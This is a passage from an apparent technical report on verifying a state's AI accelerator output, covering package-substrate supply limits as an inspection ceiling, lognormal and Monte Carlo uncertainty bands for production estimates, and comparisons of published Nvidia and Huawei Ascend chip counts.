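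Inspectors could expose the lie more directly by looking at a wafer just before the saw cuts it. SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* describes this stage, when the dies are in place and the manufacturer has added solder bumps to the back of the interposer. Inspectors could then count the packages and the memory stacks in each, although a dummy piece of silicon may still look like memory.

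## Package substrates as an independent ceiling

Every package start uses one ABF substrate, the layered board under the interposer, so the number of substrates a state has obtained limits the number of accelerators it could have finished:

finished accelerators ≤ ABF substrates × packaging yield

The invented state has enough memory for 1.13 million package starts a year, so it also needs 1.13 million good substrates a year. An inspector can check the number of substrates without knowing anything about the bonders.

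### How manufacturers build a substrate

The connection pads on a die are micrometers apart, while the wires on a circuit board are hundreds of micrometers to millimeters apart. Tom's Hardware's *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026* explains that the substrate spreads the chip's connections until they are far enough apart for the board. The substrate also distributes power and supports the package mechanically. An accelerator's interposer does some of the spreading, but its connections are still too close together for a circuit board.

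Manufacturers build a package substrate on a rigid core of resin reinforced with glass cloth. They press insulating film onto the core, drill microscopic holes through the film with a laser, and plate copper into the holes and onto the surface to form wiring. They repeat these steps to add more layers on both sides of the core. The Japanese substrate maker Ibiden lists a "10-X-10" structure, with ten layers on each side of the core, as its leading design for 2026.

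Onto Innovation, which sells inspection equipment, points out that a defect in any one layer can spoil the substrate. Losses therefore compound much as they do in a memory stack. If 80 percent of 20-layer substrates are good, each layer succeeds about 98.9 percent of the time. At that rate, only 73 percent of 28-layer substrates would be good.

### Who makes the film, the glass cloth and the substrates

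Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, has over 95 percent of the market for the film, and QYResearch's *ABF(味之素積層膜)* estimates that almost 99 percent of production takes place in Japan. Ajinomoto was running at full capacity in the second quarter of 2026, making about 2 million square meters a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts critical chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*. It plans to expand capacity by about half by 2030, and TrendForce reports that a third plant should open in 2032.

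A supplier at "full utilization" may still be able to produce more. Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026) notes that the company could raise output by moving from one shift to several. An inspector who treated current film output as a ceiling would make the same mistake as assuming that a two-shift bonding plant could never add a night shift.

Supply of the core's glass cloth is almost as concentrated. High-end substrates use T-glass, which expands very little when heated and so helps keep the package flat during assembly. The Japanese company Nittobo has about 90 percent of the market, and TrendForce expects no new capacity from it before mid-2027. DIGITIMES reported in April 2026 that Asahi Kasei was entering the market, and CENS describes a plan by Taiwan Glass to expand from four high-grade production lines to twelve.

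More companies make finished substrates, and estimates of their shares conflict. Tom's Hardware reports that Unimicron, Ibiden and Shinko together hold roughly three-quarters of the market. A QYResearch report puts the top five makers' share at about 72 percent of revenue in 2025, so the two figures can't both be right if they measure the same thing.

Fewer companies supply substrates for AI servers than supply package substrates in general. *AI Server Build-up Substrate Industry Market Share and Trend* (SEMIVISION, 2024) put Ibiden's share of the AI-server segment at 85 percent in 2023 and forecast that it would fall to 55 percent by 2026 as Unimicron's rose. TVBS News reports that only those two companies can make the most advanced AI-server substrates. If that is right, inspectors with access to both companies' delivery records could trace most of the legal supply.

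Substrates were scarce in 2026. Goldman Sachs expected demand to exceed supply by around 10 percent in the second half of the year, and by 42 percent in 2028. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and large cloud companies had reserved capacity through 2028. Ibiden plans to spend 500 billion yen on expansion over three years, according to *Japan's Ibiden channels US$3.3bn into IC substrate expansion for AI servers* (Chiang).

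It is less clear which input is holding production back. 聯合新聞網's *ABF 載板長期結構性供不應求 台廠搶先擴日廠 Ibiden 也加碼大擴產* attributes the constraint to shortages of film and T-glass and to slow equipment deliveries. But Digital Today relayed Ajinomoto's statement in June that it could meet demand for film through 2030. Ajinomoto has an interest in reassuring its customers, though it could be right about film while substrates remain scarce for the other reasons.

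### From panels to packages

Substrate makers process many substrates together on a large rectangular panel, then cut them apart. A common panel measures about 510 by 515 millimeters. If each substrate is 80 millimeters on a side, six fit in each direction, for a total of 36. The example has no figures for substrates, so this calculation assumes that size and a substrate yield of 80 percent:

36 × 0.80 = 28.8 good substrates per panel

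1.13 million ÷ 28.8 = about 39,000 panels a year

The substrate yield is separate from the packaging yield, because a bad substrate that the maker catches never becomes a package start.

The 80 percent yield is a guess, and perhaps a low one. In the investment blog *ABF*, nikhs puts yields for this type of substrate at 90 to 95 percent, which would reduce the requirement to between 33,000 and 35,000 panels. To calculate a ceiling, an inspector should assume that every substrate is good, in which case 39,000 panels would provide about 1.4 million.

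The count of 36 also assumes the maker can use nearly the whole panel. SemiAnalysis describes an Intel test piece, 240 millimeters on a side, that takes up a quarter of a panel. Three 80-millimeter substrates would fill that width exactly and leave no room for saw cuts. A plant working in quarters of that size could therefore fit only four substrates in each, or 16 per panel, and would need about 88,000 panels to supply the example.

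As with interposers, the count falls in steps as size increases. *Advanced Packaging & Substrates*, an online presentation relaying estimates by STF Research, gives package areas equal to squares 55 millimeters on a side for Nvidia's Hopper generation (which includes the H100), 75 for the B200 and 90 for Rubin. Ibiden's roadmap has 110-millimeter substrates in 2028 and 130-millimeter ones from 2030. The table uses the same 80 percent yield for every size, although larger substrates are harder to make.

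| Side of substrate | Substrates per panel | Panels a year for 1.13 million package starts |
|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 81 | 17,000 |
| 75 or 80 mm | 36 | 39,000 |
| 90 or 100 mm | 25 | 57,000 |
| 110 or 120 mm | 16 | 88,000 |
| 130 mm | 9 | 157,000 |

An inspector who knew the number of panels but assumed 80-millimeter substrates would overestimate output by 44 percent if the plant was making 90-millimeter ones.

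### Film and glass per accelerator

The amount of film in a substrate depends on its area and number of layers. QYResearch cites Ajinomoto's comparison of a PC substrate with six layers of film and a high-performance substrate with 18 layers and 3.5 times the area. Multiplying the two ratios gives about ten times as much film.

Ibiden's roadmap would raise film use further. The next table divides all the film on a 510 by 515 millimeter panel, including offcuts, among the substrates that fit on it. It excludes yield losses.

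| Year | Side of substrate | Layers | Film per substrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 90 mm | 20 | 0.21 m² |
| 2028 | 110 mm | 24 | 0.39 m² |
| 2030 | 130 mm | 28 | 0.82 m² |

The film used per substrate nearly quadruples from 2026 to 2030. Glass cloth use would grow more slowly, because the cloth is in the core and the extra layers go outside the core. If the core kept the same number of sheets of cloth, the 2030 substrate would use about 2.8 times as much cloth as the 2026 one.

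Even so, film is a very loose limit on a single state's output. With 20 layers on each of its 39,000 panels, the invented state would use about 205,000 square meters of film a year, or 0.18 square meters per good substrate. Ajinomoto makes about 24 million square meters a year, so film for more than a million accelerators would take less than 1 percent of that supply, or less than 3 percent if waste tripled the amount used.

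Restricting film supplies to China might achieve little. The Chinese outlet JW Insights, citing unnamed sources, reported in 2026 that Ajinomoto would cut supplies to mainland customers by 30 percent. QYResearch puts mainland China's share of film purchases at about 14 percent, which would be around 3.3 million square meters a year at Ajinomoto's current output. A 30 percent cut would leave enough film for about 13 million substrates like the one in the example. Chinese companies need most of that film for other products, but the government could give accelerators priority. It would have more trouble finding plants that could turn the film into good 20-layer substrates.

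### How independent the count is

The substrate count comes from different companies than the bonder count. An inspector would get bonder sales figures from firms such as Hanmi in Korea, and substrate delivery figures from firms such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan. To falsify both, a state would have to get help from companies in several countries or mislead them all. An error in the assumed speed of a bonder also wouldn't affect the substrate count.

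This advantage is smaller if the state makes its own substrates, because the same government could then alter both sets of records. Both estimates also use the same packaging yield. If the true yield were 70 percent instead of the assumed 95 percent, both would overestimate finished accelerators by the same proportion, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Any statistical method that combines the counts has to allow for this shared error.

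Other products use the same materials and factories. *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage* (Wang, 2026) attributes the shortage to demand for ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and Quartr's *Ibiden (4062) Q1 2027 earnings summary* lists AI servers, network switches and general-purpose servers among Ibiden's sources of demand. Gartner expects shipments of about 14 million servers in 2026, including 3.7 million AI servers, according to I-Connect007. The other 10 million or so each need at least one processor, and each processor needs a substrate. Apple and other makers of consumer devices also compete for T-glass, according to Tom's Hardware.

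The size and layer count of a substrate don't show what it is for. MarketPublishers' *Global ABF Substrates for Server & HPC Market Growth 2026-2032* describes server substrates with more than 20 layers and more than four times the size of PC substrates. A state could therefore order accelerator substrates and describe them as server parts. Inspectors could expose this by comparing the pads on a sample with those on the accelerator's interposer, because the wiring of a finished substrate has to match a particular package design. For the same reason, a state could not simply move a stock of server substrates to its accelerator line, although it could redirect film, glass cloth or time on a panel line.

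Another problem is that a state could easily store a stockpile of substrates. The 1.13 million in the example would cover about 7,200 square meters laid side by side, but stacked in trays twenty high they would need only about 360 square meters of floor. A shortage makes it expensive to buy more substrates than a plant can use, but it also gives an honest company a reason to build up a reserve. An inspector could not tell from the size of a large order alone whether the buyer was worried about supply or planning a hidden line.

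Substitute materials also weaken the limit, but some do so less than their names suggest. Glass-core substrates use glass only for the middle layer and still need insulating film on both sides. A plant that uses Intel's EMIB has no interposer wafers to count, but inspectors could still count its substrates.

Chinese substitutes for Ajinomoto's film are a more direct challenge. Huazheng New Material reportedly has a line that can make 3 million square meters a year and plans to double its capacity at the end of 2026. Newface, another developer, has reportedly qualified its film only for products with fewer than nine build-up layers. No Chinese film yet matches those used in flagship accelerators with the most layers. Reliability testing takes one to three years, though a government that needed accelerators quickly might skip some tests and accept more failures in use. The information on Chinese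 films comes largely from Chinese media reports.

A state could instead design accelerators that need simpler substrates. Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly puts its two logic dies on separate interposers and connects them through the substrate. Tom's Hardware reports that this design makes Huawei less dependent on substrates with many layers. An inspector who counted only deliveries from the makers of the most advanced substrates might miss the substrates Huawei uses.

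### When the ceiling is tight enough to use

A ceiling based on panel capacity usually excludes only extreme claims. Suppose a state's substrate plants can process 200,000 panels a year for all products. If every panel held 36 good accelerator substrates, the state could start 7.2 million packages, more than six times the example's output. An inspector could reject a claim that it made 10 million accelerators of that size, but could not tell whether it made one million or two. To narrow the range, the inspector would need records of what the plants made on those panels.

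Finished substrates give a much tighter limit if inspectors can identify the design and account for stocks. The number available for assembly in a year is the opening stock plus deliveries, minus the closing stock and any rejects that inspectors have seen destroyed. If that comes to 1.2 million for the invented state and the packaging yield is 95 percent, the state could finish at most 1.14 million accelerators. Its bonders could supply memory for 1.54 million if they ran nonstop, so the substrate count would lower that ceiling by about a quarter.

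The result depends heavily on the opening stock. If the state had hidden another 400,000 substrates before inspections began, it could finish 1.52 million accelerators, and the substrate count would be almost no help. Inspectors would need delivery records from before the agreement, or several years of monitoring to notice that the state was assembling more packages than its recorded substrates allowed.

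Delivery records can also help find an undeclared line. If a supplier shipped 100,000 substrates designed for an accelerator to a company with no declared packaging plant, inspectors would have good reason to look for one. At a 95 percent packaging yield, that delivery would be enough for 95,000 finished accelerators, however many bonders the hidden plant had.

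## How the uncertainties multiply

The invented state can make about 1.08 million accelerators a year, but an inspector would not know any of the inputs behind that figure exactly. The inspector can express this uncertainty about each input as a band factor, a number k such that the inspector is 90 percent confident that the true value lies between the central estimate divided by k and the central estimate times k. For example, a throughput of 200 dies an hour with a band factor of 1.5 means a range of 133 to 300.

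Risk analysts call this measure the error factor. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Britton, Al Hassan and Ring), a NASA guide to estimating how often components fail, defines it as the square root of the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th, so a factor of 1 means certainty.

### Why errors in a product add as logarithms

If an inspector overestimates both throughput and productive hours by 20 percent, the output estimate will be 44 percent too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition (ln 1.2 + ln 1.2 = ln 1.44). They also turn division into subtraction, so terms that the equation divides by, such as stack height, can be handled the same way.

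Analysts usually model each uncertain input with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed. A lognormal quantity can't be negative, and it is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. If every input is lognormal and the errors are independent, the product of the inputs is exactly lognormal too, so the inspector can calculate the band for the output by hand.

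Another reason statisticians often give is that the product of many independent factors tends toward a lognormal shape, whatever the shapes of the individual factors. That argument is weak here because the example has only five uncertain factors, and one is much more uncertain than the rest.

The exact shape of each distribution matters little. The standard international guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM 2008) recommends a flat distribution when an expert can give only upper and lower limits. If the inspector treated the five ranges used below as hard limits, with all values between them equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the combined band factor would be about 1.65 instead of 1.69.

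The lognormal is a poor fit for percentages because it has no upper limit. In the example, the stack yield and packaging yield multiply to 84 percent. With a band factor of 1.15, about 2 percent of the distribution lies above a yield of 100 percent, which is impossible. The effect on the combined band is small, but an inspector who is less certain of the yield would need a distribution that stops at 100 percent.

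The central estimate also has to be the median, the value that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median, and the gap grows with the uncertainty. In the example, the mean is 1.13 million accelerators, about 5 percent above the median. Britton and colleagues recommend holding the median fixed when widening a range. An analyst who holds the mean fixed instead lowers the central estimate, even though only the uncertainty has changed.

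### The example's band

The band factors in this table are assumptions, like the example's other inputs. "Yield" combines stack yield and packaging yield, and "product mix" refers to the number of DRAM dies in an average accelerator.

| Input | Central value | Band factor | 90% range | (ln k)² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool count | 100 bonders | 1.1 | 91 to 110 | 0.009 | 3% |
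| Throughput | 200 dies an hour | 1.5 | 133 to 300 | 0.164 | 60% |
| Productive hours | 70% of all hours | 1.25 | 56% to 87.5% | 0.050 | 18% |
| Yield | 84% | 1.15 | 73% to 97% | 0.020 | 7% |
| Product mix | 96 dies per accelerator | 1.2 | 80 to 115 | 0.033 | 12% |

Independent errors partly cancel, because a bonder that is slower than the inspector thinks may also run for longer. For this reason the rule is to add the squares of the logarithms and then take the square root:

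ln K = √(0.009 + 0.164 + 0.050 + 0.020 + 0.033) = √0.276 = 0.525

K = e^0.525 = 1.69

The 90 percent band therefore runs from 0.64 million accelerators a year (1.08 million ÷ 1.69) to 1.82 million (1.08 million × 1.69), so the top is almost three times the bottom.

Many engineers would combine percentage errors instead of logarithms. JCGM gives that rule for products as an approximation that works when the errors are small. Here it combines errors of 10, 50, 25, 15 and 20 percent into one of 62 percent, giving a range of 0.41 to 1.74 million. The low end is much too low, because subtracting 50 percent halves a number, while dividing it by 1.5 removes only a third.

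Multiplying all five band factors gives the worst case:

1.1 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.15 × 1.2 = 2.85

If every input were at the end of its range in the same direction, the range would stretch to between 0.38 and 3.06 million accelerators. If the errors are independent, the chance that the memory could support more than 3.06 million is about 1 in 1,900. An inspector who reported this worst-case range as a 90 percent band would therefore greatly overstate the uncertainty.

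### How far to trust the band factors

This calculation is only as reliable as its input ranges, which people tend to make too narrow. According to Britton and colleagues, experts asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles are likely to give values closer to the 25th and 75th. If that were true of all five ranges in the table, the true band factor would be about 3.6, and output could be between 0.30 and 3.9 million. That range is wider than the worst case, so overconfidence about the inputs could cause more error than the choice of rule for combining them.

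The throughput range looks the most doubtful. The earlier check against world HBM sales gave 160 to 630 dies per productive hour, a band factor of about 2. Raising the throughput factor from 1.5 to 2 increases the combined factor from 1.69 to 2.16.

The yield range applies only to experienced producers. Its lowest combined yield is 73 percent, but CXMT's reported HBM3E stack yield was 20 to 30 percent. At a stack yield of 25 percent, the example's bonders could support about 300,000 accelerators, less than half the bottom of the band. An inspector who doesn't know whether a plant's operator is experienced should calculate two bands, because a single wide band would be centered on a yield that neither an experienced producer nor a new one is likely to have.

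Product mix can jump in the same way. The factor of 1.2 assumes that the inspector roughly knows what the plant makes. If the plant might be making 8-high stacks instead of 12-high ones, the number of accelerators could be 50 percent higher, and values in between would be plausible only if the plant made both.

### Which input to measure first

Throughput accounts for about 60 percent of the variance, which is the sum of the squared terms. If the inspector knew throughput to within 5 percent, its band factor would fall from 1.5 to 1.05. This would reduce the combined factor to 1.40 and narrow the band to between 0.77 and 1.51 million. The next table shows the effect of making the same improvement to each input alone.

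| Input known to within 5% | Combined band factor |
|---|---|
| None | 1.69 |
| Tool count | 1.68 |
| Yield | 1.66 |
| Product mix | 1.64 |
| Productive hours | 1.61 |
| Throughput | 1.40 |
| All except throughput | 1.52 |

Counting bonders more carefully would barely reduce the uncertainty in the output estimate, even though the method starts from that count. Knowing throughput alone to within 5 percent would reduce it more than knowing all four other inputs to within 5 percent.

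Measuring throughput more precisely would also help little. Even if the inspector knew the rate perfectly, the combined factor would still be 1.40 to two decimal places, because nearly all of the remaining variance would come from the other inputs. Productive hours would then contribute the most variance, at 44 percent, followed by product mix at 29 percent.

### The same calculation as a simulation

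Adding squares works for a chain of multiplications and divisions, but it cannot handle every rule an inspector might need. The alternative is a Monte Carlo simulation, which tries thousands of possible combinations of inputs. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a supplement to the standard guide, sets out a procedure that looks like this for the example:

1. Choose the number of trials, such as 10,000.
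2. For each trial, draw a random value for each of the five inputs from its distribution. One draw might be 104 bonders, 170 dies an hour, 75 percent utilization, 80 percent yield and 90 dies per accelerator.
3. Put those values into the equation to get one possible annual output. For this draw, it is about 1.03 million accelerators.
4. Sort the 10,000 results from smallest to largest.
5. Take the middle result as the central estimate, and the results 5 percent of the way in from each end as the limits of the band.

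In the example, the limits would be close to 0.64 million and 1.82 million. With 10,000 trials, they would typically vary by less than 1 percent from run to run. Quadrupling the number of trials would halve that variation but would not reduce the uncertainty in the inputs.

Simulation is most useful when the equation takes the smaller of two quantities, as the full equation for accelerators does. The method of adding squares assumes that the output responds smoothly to each input. In the example, though, memory and interposers can support almost the same number of accelerators, so a small increase in memory raises output only until interposers run out. OIML's conditions for Monte Carlo rule out sudden jumps in the output but allow this kind of kink.

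Epoch AI estimates how much memory and packaging capacity chip designers consume with a simulation of 10,000 draws. It sets a low, a middle and a high value for each input, such as die yield or packages per wafer, and reports the results with 90 percent intervals. In about 5 percent of the draws for 2025 as a whole, the four designers it covers used more HBM than the world's supply. Since that is impossible, those draws must contain errors in demand, supply or both.

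### Errors that move together

The factor of 1.69 depends on the five errors being independent, which they probably aren't at a new plant. Staff who are still learning may run the bonders slowly, stop them often and produce many bad stacks. An inspector who assumed the performance of an experienced plant would then overestimate throughput, hours and yield, and these errors would compound.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation coefficient r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together in proportion. For each correlated pair, the inspector adds another term to the sum of squares:

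2 × r × ln k₁ × ln k₂

If throughput and yield have a correlation of 0.5, the sum gains an extra term of 2 × 0.5 × 0.405 × 0.140 = 0.057. This raises the sum from 0.276 to 0.333 and the combined band factor from 1.69 to 1.78.

| Errors that move together | Correlation | Band factor | Range (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.69 | 0.64 to 1.82 |
| Throughput and yield | 0.5 | 1.78 | 0.60 to 1.92 |
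| Throughput, hours and yield | 0.5 for each pair | 1.96 | 0.55 to 2.11 |
| Throughput, hours and yield | 1 for each pair | 2.22 | 0.49 to 2.38 |
| All five | 1 for each pair | 2.85 | 0.38 to 3.06 |

The last row is the worst case again, so multiplying the band factors is correct when all the errors have a single cause. Otherwise, it overstates the combined uncertainty.

Published estimates sometimes assume complete correlation between errors without stating it. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, Google's supply of TPUs, its own AI chips, was 232,000 to 399,000 of one generation and 29,000 to 229,000 of another. It gives the total as 261,000 to 628,000, adding the two low ends and the two high ends, which is the range complete correlation would produce. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 313,000 to 573,000.

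Choosing a correlation coefficient for a foreign chip plant would be mostly guesswork. JCGM suggests avoiding the problem by making the common cause a separate input. In a simulation, the inspector could first draw a level of experience for the plant, then draw a throughput, utilization and yield typical of that level. If the inspector already knows that the plant is new, they should lower the central estimate. JCGM advises against widening a range to cover an error whose direction and size are known.

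Errors can also cancel. Suppose an inspector divides a known output per calendar hour by an assumed utilization of 70 percent to get a throughput, then later multiplies by the same 70 percent. The assumed utilization drops out, even if it is wrong. If the factor of 1.5 described the uncertainty in output per calendar hour, and the plant kept the same hours as the plants the rate came from, the combined factor would be 1.61, because a separate factor for hours would count the same uncertainty twice.

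### Joining the memory and interposer estimates

The interposer count gave a central estimate of 1.09 million accelerators, close to the memory estimate of 1.08 million. To compare two ways of combining these estimates, we assume that the interposer estimate also has a band factor of 1.69 and that its errors are independent of those in the memory estimate.

If both estimates measure the same output, the inspector should average them. This applies when the figures describe parts that the plant actually used, for example when records show how many dies it bonded and how many interposer wafers it processed, and all of those parts went into accelerators in the period. Each estimate is then a separate reading of one number. According to JCGM, averaging n independent readings divides the error by √n. With two readings, the calculation is:

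ln K = 0.525 ÷ √2 = 0.372, so K = 1.45

The band is then 0.75 to 1.57 million around a central estimate of 1.09 million. This is probably too narrow, because the two estimates share some inputs. Both use the same packaging yield, and a mistake about which product the plant makes would affect both the stacks per accelerator and the packages per wafer. If the estimates shared all the error in yield and product mix, averaging them would give an uncertainty factor of 1.50.

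Comparing the two estimates before averaging them also helps catch mistakes. If both measure the same output and their errors are independent, they should differ by more than a factor of 2.1 only about 10 percent of the time. A larger gap suggests that the inspector has misjudged an input or that some parts did not go into accelerators.

Averaging the estimates is wrong if each one is a separate limit on output. A count of bonders gives one maximum for the number of accelerators the state could make, and a count of available interposer wafers gives another. Output can't exceed the smaller of the two.

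The central estimate of output is then below both medians. Each limit has a 50 percent chance of exceeding its own median, but there is only a 25 percent chance that both do. The state has a 50 percent chance of being able to reach the output that each limit has a 71 percent chance of exceeding, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. That output is about 16 percent below either median.

| Method | Central estimate (millions) | 90% range (millions) |
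|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 1.08 | 0.64 to 1.82 |
| Two measurements of one output | 1.09 | 0.75 to 1.57 |
| Two limits, of which the smaller binds | 0.91 | 0.58 to 1.38 |

An inspector who took the smaller of the two central estimates, 1.08 million, would be about 18 percent above the correct median for two limits. The gap is this large because the limits are close together. If the state had interposers for twice as many accelerators as its memory could support, the median would be less than 1 percent below the memory estimate, because interposers would rarely be the limit. The gap would also disappear if the two limits had the same median and shared all their errors, since both would then be too high or too low by the same factor.

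Deciding which rule applies takes some knowledge of the plant. A state that planned its memory and packaging as one line would have tried to match their capacities, since extra bonders or wafers cost money and add no accelerators. Both counts would then be evidence of the same planned output, and the best estimate would lie between the results of the two rules.

In the world market, packaging was scarcer than memory in late 2024, and memory was scarcer a year later. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only 64 to 68 percent of HBM throughout 2024, but 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025. In both periods, averaging a memory estimate with a packaging estimate would have overstated what those companies could make.

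### When parts are in storage

The rule that the smaller limit binds fails when parts can be stored, because parts left over from one year can fill a shortage in the next. For example, a different state from the one in the example above might have enough memory for 1.4 million package starts and enough interposers for 0.8 million in its first year, with the numbers reversed in its second. Applying the rule to each year separately gives 0.8 million twice, or 1.6 million. But the state could store memory for 0.6 million packages in the first year and use it in the second. Its true limit is therefore 2.2 million, almost 40 percent more.

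Companies store memory on this scale. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the raw materials Nvidia held for its GPUs in January 2026 was HBM, which would be worth roughly $1.4 billion. Epoch AI's estimates probably also reflect Chinese stockpiling ahead of US export controls. In those estimates, 36 to 38 percent of world HBM supply went somewhere other than the four designers in the last quarter of 2024, compared with 15 percent in the next quarter.

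An inspector can allow for storage by applying the rule to running totals instead of single years. Total package starts up to any date cannot exceed the number allowed by all the memory, or all the interposers, that the state has had by then, including opening stock. This limit is looser, but it holds even when parts are stored, as long as the figure for opening stock is right. Processing time, unlike parts, cannot be stored, so hours that a packaging line stands idle in January cannot be used in June.

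Stored parts also distort an average of the memory and interposer estimates. If a plant bonded a million memory stacks and put a quarter of them in a warehouse, the memory estimate would overstate accelerator output, and averaging it with an accurate interposer estimate would remove only part of the error.

### Why more years do not help much

A stockpile accumulates over several years, and the errors in estimating it don't average out if they share a source. In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates ten resistors against the same standard resistor, whose own value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, then connects them in series. The uncertainty in the total is 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten resistors in the same direction. If the ten errors were independent, it would be 0.32 ohms.

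If the estimate assumes that each bonder handles 200 dies an hour but the true rate is 150, estimated output is too high by a third every year. The same error applies to all 100 bonders, so it does not average out in a larger plant.

Three years of the example's production would total 3.23 million accelerators. If each year's errors were independent, the band factor for the total would fall from 1.69 to roughly 1.35. If the same errors repeated every year, it would stay at 1.69, and the range would be 1.91 to 5.46 million. The actual factor probably lies between the two. If the errors in hours and yield were new each year, while those in tool count, throughput and product mix persisted, the factor would be about 1.62 after three years. It would not fall below 1.58 however many years were added.

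Timing errors shrink relative to the total as the period gets longer. Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones, partly because a wrong guess about when a manufacturer used a part often just moves it to another quarter of the same year. An inspector who doesn't know if a plant packaged a batch in December or January could be off by one batch, whether the stockpile took one year or five to build. A throughput error of 25 percent, by contrast, grows from about 270,000 accelerators in the example's first year to more than 1.3 million after five.

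## How far published estimates of chip output disagree

The invented example's band factor of 1.69 depends on assumed ranges for throughput, hours and the other inputs. Published estimates of real chip output give a rough idea of how large errors are in practice. Analysts often agree to within 10 percent for the US companies that design AI chips, but the highest 2025 estimate for Huawei's Ascend AI chips is four times the lowest.

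### Estimates that start from sales

Epoch AI's model of chip components covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. It starts from revenue and doesn't use tool counts. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's revenue from AI computing hardware ($111 billion from February to October 2025), splits it among chip generations using what Nvidia told investors, then divides by an estimated price per chip.

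The model then adds chips that the companies had made but not yet sold, and works back to the parts they contained:

CoWoS wafers = accelerators made ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Epoch AI uses the interposer equation in reverse, then compares the result with CoWoS capacity to find the share of world supply that each company used. It interpolates capacity between year-end figures. For memory, it estimates world supply by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share. Its ranges come from a Monte Carlo simulation.

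Epoch AI's central estimates are mostly close to those of other analysts:

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Other estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) | 3% lower |
| AMD, CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) | 9% higher |
| AMD, CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) | 6% higher |
| Google, CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan) | 27% lower |
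| Google, CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan) | 16% lower |
| Google, CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) | 1% higher |
| TSMC, 3-nanometer wafers, first quarter of 2025 | 244,000 | 215,000 (SemiAnalysis) | 13% higher |

The gap for Google may come from a difference in definition. JP Morgan attributes the wafers to Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips but also works for other customers, such as Meta. JP Morgan does not publish its method, so Epoch AI could not confirm this explanation.

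These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because the analysts may share sources. Epoch AI takes its CoWoS capacity figures largely from SemiWiki, then cites SemiWiki's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares of CoWoS demand as support for its own. Analysts also listen to the same earnings calls and read the same trade press. If a widely repeated capacity figure was wrong, several estimates could agree and all be wrong.

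Nvidia has provided a better test. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's sales model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is 7.5 percent too high for Hopper and 15 percent too low for Blackwell, but only 2 percent too low for the total. The test is not fully independent, because Epoch AI took Huang's figures into account when it chose its Hopper prices. Huang also gave the Blackwell number as 6 million, counting each package's two logic dies separately, and a reader who missed this would have doubled the Blackwell count.

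A 2025 write-down by Nvidia provides a check on Epoch AI's estimates of production costs. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, a chip designed for China, after the United States blocked their export. Dividing that amount by Epoch AI's estimated cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports.

These comparisons offer some support for Epoch AI's figures for packages per wafer and packaging yield, which an inspector would also need, but they do not test an estimate based on a count of bonders. The model does not use throughput or productive hours, which cause 78 percent of the variance in the invented example. A state with a hidden plant also would not publish its sales.

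### Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025

Huawei's main AI chips in 2025 were the Ascend 910B, with one logic die and four HBM stacks, and the 910C, with two logic dies and eight stacks. Epoch AI collected several estimates of how many of these chips Huawei made. The investment research firm Bernstein expected equal numbers of the two models, Bloomberg reported a figure for the 910C alone, and the US Commerce Department gave a single total. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), gave the highest total.

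| Source | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | Not given | About 300,000 | Not given |
| US Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

Epoch AI mostly adopted SemiAnalysis's numbers, which it trusted because they came with far more detail than the other estimates, so its figures are not independent.

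The Commerce Department's figure may be low because it includes only chips made entirely within China, a possibility that Epoch AI raises. Some evidence suggests that few Ascend chips were made that way. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. In a later study of Huawei, Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory in the Ascend 910C.

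The TSMC dies could have supplied all of Huawei's production. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, and SemiAnalysis had put the number of 910Cs that year at about 50,000. Together with the 805,000 for 2025, those chips contain about 2 million dies. Even if 30 percent of packages had failed, 2.9 million dies would have been just enough. Officials who counted only fully domestic chips could therefore have reported 200,000 or fewer without contradicting SemiAnalysis.

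Patel and colleagues reject the official figure for a different reason. They argue that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. This capacity estimate does not show how many dies SMIC actually made.

SemiAnalysis and Bernstein disagree mainly about product mix. Their totals differ by only 15 percent, but SemiAnalysis's includes many more 910Cs. It would take 1.46 million dies and 5.8 million memory stacks, compared with 1.05 million and 4.2 million for Bernstein's. An inspector counting parts would therefore need to find 39 percent more dies to match SemiAnalysis's estimate than to match Bernstein's.

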